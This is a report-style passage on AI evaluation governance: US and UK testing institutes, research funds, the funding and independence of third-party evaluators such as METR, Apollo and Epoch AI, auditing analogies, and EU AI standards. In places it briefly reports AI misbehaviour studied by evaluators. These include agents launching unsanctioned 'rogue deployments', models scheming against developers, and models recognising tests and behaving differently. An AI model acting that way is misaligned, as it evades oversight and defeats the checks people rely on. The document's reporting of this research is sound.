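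The White House also restricted what CAISI could publish. In May it had the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's order on AI security. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes this partly as a contest over who would control testing. The halt seemed temporary, but CAISI had not resumed publication by November.

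By then, two former officials had told AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

The second group can point to Britain as an example. AISI is part of a government department and one of its leaders advises the prime minister, which Transformer counts as a strength. Closeness to government may therefore matter less than whether an institute can publish unwelcome results and whether its director can survive a political quarrel. CAISI had lost both protections before the new reporting arrangement began. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed report on how a model attacks computers could help attackers. But a summary of how well a model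 resisted misuse would be much less risky, and the White House stopped the assessments altogether.

OpenAI defended CAISI and asked for it to have more money and responsibilities. A company that is afraid of its own technology might well want a competent public tester. It might also prefer CAISI to security agencies, which could delay its products. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill, would make CAISI even more acceptable to companies. CAISI would have no power to regulate. It could publish its evaluations, but it would need a developer's consent to reveal any information the developer had supplied, and no government in the United States could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities.

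These terms might persuade companies to show CAISI more than they would show a regulator, but they would also let a company block the publication of embarrassing details. The bill would help CAISI recruit by letting it hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, though that is a small number for a body meant to assess both American and foreign models.

The government may come to rely on testers whom companies hire. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3, the White House and six companies that had signed its AI accord agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A public institute also doesn't depend on a company's fee, though it needs the company's goodwill as long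 as access is voluntary.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays for research outside government through the Alignment Project, the pooled fund it launched in 2025. Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes and two British research agencies joined the companies and philanthropists contributing to it. Each government can see that others are paying, which partly solves the problem of governments waiting for one another. Canada already has its own programme, so the pool lets it support British-led work without setting up a second competition.

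Schmidt Sciences and several smaller philanthropic and investment funds also contributed. The UK government gave a figure for only one of the four companies in the pool, OpenAI, which provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

In February 2026, the Alignment Project awarded its first grants, averaging about £450,000, to 60 projects in eight countries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project can also offer computing power, credits for using AI models, advice from the institute's researchers and introductions to investors. An academic who wants to test a method for keeping a large model under control may need the computing power more than the money.

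An expert advisory board leads the project. Its members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, a Google DeepMind researcher, and Zico Kolter, a director of the OpenAI Foundation. They are well qualified to recognise good research, but some have ties to companies whose models the researchers may criticise. The government did not say in its announcement who made the final choices or whether board members recused themselves from any of them.

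OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 average projects, and the company can learn from anything that all 60 publish. But it could have read those papers without contributing, so it presumably wanted something more. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that no single organisation could solve the hardest problems and that independent teams should test different approaches. That is a good reason to contribute for a company that takes the danger seriously. OpenAI also gained a minister's public thanks and closer contact with researchers it might hire. And it helped AISI, which tests its models, although the money goes to outside researchers and not to AISI's testers.

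Pooling money makes a fund easier to start than to sustain. In February the government expected a second round to open in the summer. According to the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though AISI plans other academic grants. A university that hired people on a one-off grant may have to find other funding for their salaries.

### AI Forge

The US programme most like the Alignment Project is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. It covers interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control, and resistance to attack. Several of its topics would matter well beyond the military, including how to contain an AI agent that may be untrustworthy and how to evaluate agents that can tell they are being tested.

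In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and agreed on the programme's 15 research challenges. Universities then compete to work on them, following the procedure in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page proposal on one challenge. A governing council chooses some teams to present their ideas, then picks the winners, who get 12 months to produce results. In the first round, a team could ask for up to $1.5 million for salaries and other costs, plus computing power. By late August, 129 institutions had joined but no project had started.

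Winners should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so that researchers outside the armed forces can also use it. In this respect AI Forge would supply a public good. The companies' role is harder to reconcile with DARPA's argument that industry neglects these problems, because there would be little reason to ask companies for a list of problems they considered unimportant. More likely, they want the answers but don't want to pay for all of the research.

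DARPA's *AI Forge* web page promises participating companies greater credibility in national security and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A company that helps decide how the government will verify AI may know better than anyone which methods would fail, but it may also steer the government towards methods that suit its own products. The governing council could reduce that risk by choosing some challenges that the companies had not suggested.

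Universities also lack computing power. The House committee that approved the CAISI bill also voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics computers, data and tools. Obernolte feared that advanced research would otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

### After "safety" left the name

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the center's new priorities as American competitiveness and threats from foreign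 AI.

Much of the technical work went on as before. According to Transformer's sources, CAISI continued the model testing and research it had done under President Biden. It still studied whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, which are both security and safety problems. AISI launched the Alignment Project months after "safety" was removed from its name, and alignment is very close to the original meaning of AI safety.

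The change was greater for social harms. In October 2024 NIST helped run a two-day exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by producing false information or leaking personal data. According to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), NIST finished a report on the exercise before Trump took office but never released it, one of several documents held back because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. The report was held back months before CAISI got its name, so the renaming was probably a result of the new priorities rather than their cause. In July 2025 the administration also asked NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

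In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI. By the end of September NIST had also retitled its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). Obernolte's bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre's budget is $10 million, the same as under Biden's last spending plan. The order to stop publishing, which came with no change of name, did more than the name changes to limit what the public gets for that money.

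## Who pays evaluators, and can they stay independent?

The six AI companies that agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 had few to choose from. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) puts the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen, and most are small. They need money for staff and computers, and a model to test. Only the developer can supply a model before its release, so an evaluator that refuses the developer's money still depends on it for access.

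| Who pays | Example | What the payer can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR | The next grant |
| The company under test | Apollo Research, Accenture | The next contract, along with access to models |
| A government | METR's small contract with the European AI Office | The next contract, or permission to publish |
| Investors | Vals AI, Goodfire | Further capital, or the evaluator's independence if they sell it |
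| The whole industry, through a pooled fee | None yet in AI | Little, unless companies can leave the pool |

### Gifts, fees and shares

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, gets most of its funding from donations. It has never taken money from AI companies, and it can't accept gifts from people who work at frontier AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was then open to gifts from such employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR can now afford to be stricter. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

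METR does accept free use of companies' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that companies charge for). In one report, it disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. With $71 million promised, METR could probably pay for its own tokens, but it would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

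Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people who build and use them, had more trouble finding donors. In December 2024, it was still looking for long-term philanthropic commitments of at least $1 million a year, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). It now generally asks the companies it tests to pay a market rate. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

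These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but testers still hope to be hired again. Suppose an AI company pays a tester $2 million a year, and the tester expects five more years of work. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, writing it would cost the tester 30% of $10 million, or $3 million on average. The tester therefore has a financial reason to be gentle even if nobody offers a bonus for a good result, and a higher fee strengthens that reason.

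Apollo may soon have product sales to lose as well as evaluation fees. In January 2026 it turned from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders, and raised money from investors. It is developing software that monitors AI agents and wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using them (Apollo Research, 2026). An AI company could then buy Apollo's software while Apollo was testing that company's models. Apollo's published rules cover grants and investments but don't mention product sales. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a frequent critic of AI companies.

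Selling other services to a client has compromised an auditor's independence before. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting business and separated from it before the scandal, is now in a somewhat similar position. Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI specialists to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government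 sources.

Investors can free an evaluator from relying on one client, at least while their capital lasts. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific work, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. But investors eventually want to sell their shares, and an AI company may be the obvious buyer. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is now one of four outside organisations assessing OpenAI's models.

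In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale. An evaluator that is independent when it signs a contract may therefore have a different owner by the time it writes its report.

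### What a company controls without paying

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI could limit what SecureBio found by limiting its time, whether or not it was paying SecureBio.

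METR's early work was even more restricted. METR asked people not to say it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It had also signed non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR had free compute credits at the time, so computing power was not the main obstacle.

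METR's terms have since improved. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

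Each company could still remove confidential information about itself, and METR flagged the removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these decisions. Few evaluators are this candid, and the admission makes the report more credible, but readers still can't see what METR left out.

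Each company could also withdraw silently before agreeing to the release of its confidential information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined METR's exercise and left. Such withdrawals could make the overall picture too favourable even if every published assessment were accurate. For example, if two of eight companies deserve a bad report and one of them withdraws, only one in seven published reports will be bad, instead of one in four.

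In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. Six Apollo evaluators will spend four months looking for signs that models work against OpenAI's intentions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that they can examine only agreed models, periods and topics, and talk only to employees OpenAI selects. Apollo can't publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

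The right to report a refusal is valuable because it makes hiding something more embarrassing. But thezvi points out that these terms fall well short of what Sam Altman had promised evaluators, which was the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models but got a study of one large training run, although it can choose what to look for within that run. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

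Employees' willingness to talk also affects what evaluators learn. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who aren't sure exactly what the rules allow may tell evaluators less.

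Publicly funded evaluators can still lack the access they need. Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. Governments can also withhold information about the tests from the public. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the White House's planned testing scheme would conceal the criteria and the reasoning behind the results, so independent scholars could not check them.

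### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Dozens of mathematicians had written problems and promised to keep them confidential. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Epoch AI updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

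OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. It owned them and had most of the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most contributors had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that mathematicians should have known about the sponsor before deciding whether to take part. Some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models.

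Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who was paying and what OpenAI could see, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a slightly different account. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it told only some of them. Epoch AI was therefore largely at fault for the other contributors not knowing this, although OpenAI's terms explain why the public wasn't told its name.

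OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Commenters wanted this in writing, though one contributor doubted that anyone could check even a written promise. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. It could test many small experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raised the score, which no other AI company could do as easily.

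Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Epoch was still preparing these 50 problems when the complaints began. In April 2025 it tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The result shows why a sponsor's own score can't replace an outside test, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The released model was different, Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power.

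Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start. Its *Our funding* page now lists its commercial work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, including two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026. Epoch AI says it seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable and charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It reasons that if AI grows quickly, the shares will give it more money when its work matters most.

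A reader roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 was $22.7 million, enough to pay for the benchmark at least 11 times over. Donors could have bought the problems for everyone, but Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI now depends on a different funder, Coefficient Giving, which has provided about 96% of the money from the larger donations for which Epoch AI gives a sum.

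### An experiment with pollution auditors

It is hard to know whether evaluators go easy on AI companies, because nobody has repeated their tests under different payment arrangements. Economists have made that comparison for pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The regulator approved the auditors and limited how many plants each could take on, but every plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try another system for two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

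The experiment covered 473 plants and left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the existing system. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then returned to some of these plants, without telling the auditors which ones, and repeated about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' results earned more.

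Engineers also measured pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as if they had written down whatever would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

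The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest overall reduction that came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they were more honest under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was how auditors were paid and checked, not simply that some were unusually dishonest. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its official scheme.

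The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and who checked the work, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Central payment might have done little without the rechecks. The setting was also easier than AI testing. The law gave auditors a right to enter the plant, and another engineer could reproduce the reading from a chimney probe. AI models, unlike factories, can often recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a second evaluator could get the same falsely reassuring result as the first.

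Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors. AI has a handful of leading developers, and its evaluators are specialists who can't easily replace one another, so a biology tester can't do METR's job. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

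### The case of credit ratings

A well-known evaluator has a reputation to protect, but that may not be enough to keep it honest no matter who pays. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, also had famous names to protect. Investors paid them until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared how the two agencies rated the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit, where one would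 expect a conflict of interest to matter most.

The mortgage crisis showed how much damage this could do. Banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion on a package of home loans and hire the most generous one. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Flawed models also contributed. They assumed that house prices would not fall sharply across the whole country, and paying the agencies centrally would not have corrected that assumption.

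Ratings of ordinary company bonds held up better in the crisis. One plausible reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency loses little business by upsetting one of them, whereas a few banks supplied most of the mortgage business. Evaluators who charge frontier AI companies also have only a few possible clients.

In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign a rating agency to each new complex security, so that banks couldn't shop for a good rating. Congress replaced the requirement with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the scheme. The reform failed even after a financial crisis, which suggests that a similar one for AI would be hard to pass.

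### A clearinghouse, accreditation and a prize

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a similar system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. They chose private auditors under public oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

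The proposal would pay auditors centrally, as Gujarat did, and would not let the company choose its auditor. It calls for neutral assignment, which needn't be random. Non-random assignment may work better where auditors have different specialities. Funding shouldn't be a problem, since a fee of 0.1% on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined costs in 2025 would have raised about $47 million, more than three times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

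However, companies would opt in to the fee, whereas Gujarat's plants had no choice. A company that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, like the company in the earlier example that silently withdraws. An opt-in system would need to offer something companies want enough to accept an auditor they didn't choose. For instance, customers or insurers might insist on an accredited audit. Without such a reward or a legal obligation, the scheme would mostly audit companies that expect good reports.

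A voluntary pool has a precedent. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the beginning of the TÜV organisations that now certify products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie write that one death was enough to persuade them. But boiler owners suffered much of the harm from an explosion themselves, and making a boiler safe gave competitors no advantage. AI companies may bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and might lose their lead while waiting for an inspection.

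Accreditation is easier to introduce, but the evidence that it works on its own is weak. Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval when they reported that almost every plant complied. The US government also recognised the main credit rating agencies. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't change the incentive to please clients.

Disclosure standards such as AEF-1 cover working conditions as well as conflicts of interest, which is why outsiders know that OpenAI gave SecureBio four days for testing instead of 20. A buyer or journalist can then give less weight to a hurried test. But the standard can't force OpenAI to allow more time, and Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. If every serious evaluator refused such short deadlines, companies would have to extend them or go without a respected name on their safety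 reports, but a newcomer who accepted four days would get the job.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies. Under the prize's rules, staff from one company would help inspect another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before release, such as a model escaping its test environment. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more to match other donors, at one dollar for every two they give.

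Peer inspectors would solve the shortage of expertise, since few people understand a frontier company's systems better than its competitors do. They would also have a reason to find faults. But companies that inspect each other could tacitly agree to go easy, so much depends on who supervises them and who sees the results. They would also have to protect trade secrets. The money alone won't persuade companies of this size, but it might pay for the lawyers and organisers who could set up a first inspection.

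More inspections may not achieve much if inspectors look in the wrong places. In a separate experiment, Duflo and her colleagues doubled official inspections at some Gujarat plants, assigning the extra visits at random. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they report that compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own targeted ones did. In AI, inspectors would similarly need freedom to follow up on something worrying. The agreed topics and selected interviewees in OpenAI's contract with Apollo leave limited room for that.

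### Who has to buy an evaluation?

Laws could give evaluators more bargaining power by making companies need them, but so far they do this only weakly. At the end of September 2026, NPR reported that no law required AI companies to use outside evaluators or specified how extensive the tests must be. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, so a company can comply by reporting that it involved none.

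The European Union goes further, although its AI Act does not require an outside evaluation. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators for the most capable models. They can skip this step if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance in another way. The code therefore creates some demand for independent evaluation, but the company chooses and pays the evaluator, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

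In September, California's Governor Newsom signed one bill that sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. The idea for the verification organisations comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private bodies to check AI companies against safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might otherwise start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licence that the state can revoke would give evaluators a reason to be strict even when they might lose a client. But a register does not require anyone to hire the auditors on it.

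Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California bills, and OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. In July, Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the CAISI bill, and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced one federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft. It relies on the same kind of verification bodies. A federal law would spare companies from satisfying several states' requirements, and a licensed evaluator's approval might also help them in court after an accident.

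Some critics think outside evaluators mostly help AI companies look responsible. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes one such argument, and a commenter pointed out in response that legislators find it easier to require testing if organisations that can do it already exist. On that view, a voluntary test is worth doing even on poor terms, because it trains the people whom a later law will need. But the terms may be hard to change afterwards. If companies have spent years choosing their testers, setting deadlines and deciding what evidence the public sees, they will probably ask legislators to write those practices into law.

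## Who writes AI standards, and who pays for the work?

In Europe, companies can help write the details of a law before it binds them. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, but it describes many of these duties only in general terms. For instance, it requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable" without defining the word. Legislators left such details to technical standards, which private organisations produce with the help of experts employed mostly by other organisations.

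Two committees write most of the formal standards for AI. The international one, SC 42, belongs to ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). The European one, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

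### One standard from request to law

EN 18286, the first standard completed for the AI Act, sets out how providers of high-risk systems should organise compliance, including who is responsible, how to test a system and what to do after a serious incident. It gained legal effect 41 months after the European Commission's request.

| Step | Date | Who takes part | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, revised in 2025 | European Commission | EU taxpayers |
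| Drafting | Until October 2025 | Experts appointed by national bodies | The experts or their employers |
| Public enquiry | From October 2025 | Anyone in a member country | Whoever takes the time to comment |
| Vote | Closed June 11, 2026 | National bodies | Those bodies, partly from fees and sales |
| Adoption | July 12, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC | Their members |
| Legal effect | October 14, 2026 | European Commission, after a review | EU taxpayers |

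The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, gives the date of the request. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the dates of the draft and the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates of the last two steps.

Experts usually join through a national body, which may charge a membership fee. In the working groups that draft the text, they represent themselves or their employers, not their countries. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft. An official on one national committee told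 the group that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people outside the national bodies can comment during the enquiry. Only the national bodies can vote, and each decides its position in its own committee. Under time pressure, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The national bodies seem to have held a final vote on EN 18286 anyway.

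Most of the cost is people's time. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels, unless an employer does. Denmark's standards body runs the JTC 21 secretariat, and national bodies normally pay for the secretariats they run. Companies also help with meetings. Microsoft co-hosted a committee plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November.

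Experts assign the right to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, and the national bodies sell the finished standards. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which the Commission requests to support EU law. If these standards were free to read, national bodies would probably need higher membership fees or more public money. Higher fees would make it harder for small organisations to take part, which could narrow the range of people who write standards.

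### Why experts and employers take part

*Engineering Rules* (2019), by JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, describes how engineers wrote standards long before governments asked them to. The engineers believed that committees of experts could agree on good standards much sooner than the market would produce them, often in areas where governments didn't want to act. In 1901, for example, British engineering societies set up a committee that reduced the number of standard steel sections from 175 to 113. Steelmakers then had fewer shapes to produce, and builders could compare suppliers more easily. The engineers may have acted out of professional duty, but their employers and customers also gained.

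That arrangement works well when people mainly need to agree, as with steel sections, where almost any sensible set of standard sizes is better than none. A clause on how thoroughly to test hiring software, however, costs companies on the committee money and protects job applicants who aren't on it. The experts may feel just as strong a duty to the public, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the public will benefit.

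Companies have commercial reasons to send people to standards committees. Multinationals want European standards to match international ones so that they can use the same procedures everywhere. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also save money if a standard resembles what they already do. Participants see drafts that outsiders can't, which gives them more time to prepare. The JTC 21 secretariat offered public authorities the same advantage when it invited them to join national committees and "get early insights".

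The AI Act makes this influence more valuable. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. EN 18286 covers the quality management duties in Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). A company can comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. Providers of most high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so a vague standard may let them decide how much they need to do.

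Suppose a company spends €450,000 over three years on an expert who wants the standard to accept the company's existing paperwork. If the company sells 50 high-risk systems and would save €100,000 on each, success is worth €5 million, so the expert is worth paying for if she raises the chance of success by more than 9 percentage points. A start-up with one such system would save only €100,000, so the expert would not be worth paying for. A job applicant would gain or lose far less than either company. Olson's argument about small groups applies here too, except that the group now writes the rules as well as lobbying over them.

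Governments compete for influence too. NIST (2026) told its advisers that one of its aims was to position the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 when Corporate Europe Observatory investigated the committee. The Commission left a third European standards organisation, ETSI, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

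### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

Large technology companies wanted the European committee JTC 21 to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management instead of writing a new one. Companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would then have had little more to do. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

The problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 is about risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If hiring software unfairly rejects one applicant in a hundred, a company that considers only its own risk might weigh a possible fine against the money the software saves. Under the Act, it has to consider the harm to the applicants even if none of them complains.

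The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. The committee then went through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The companies therefore lost the main argument, despite their numbers and their control of the original text. But the resulting draft of EN 18286 labelled its annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights "informative", which means the annex is advice, not a requirement.

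### Late standards and a postponed law

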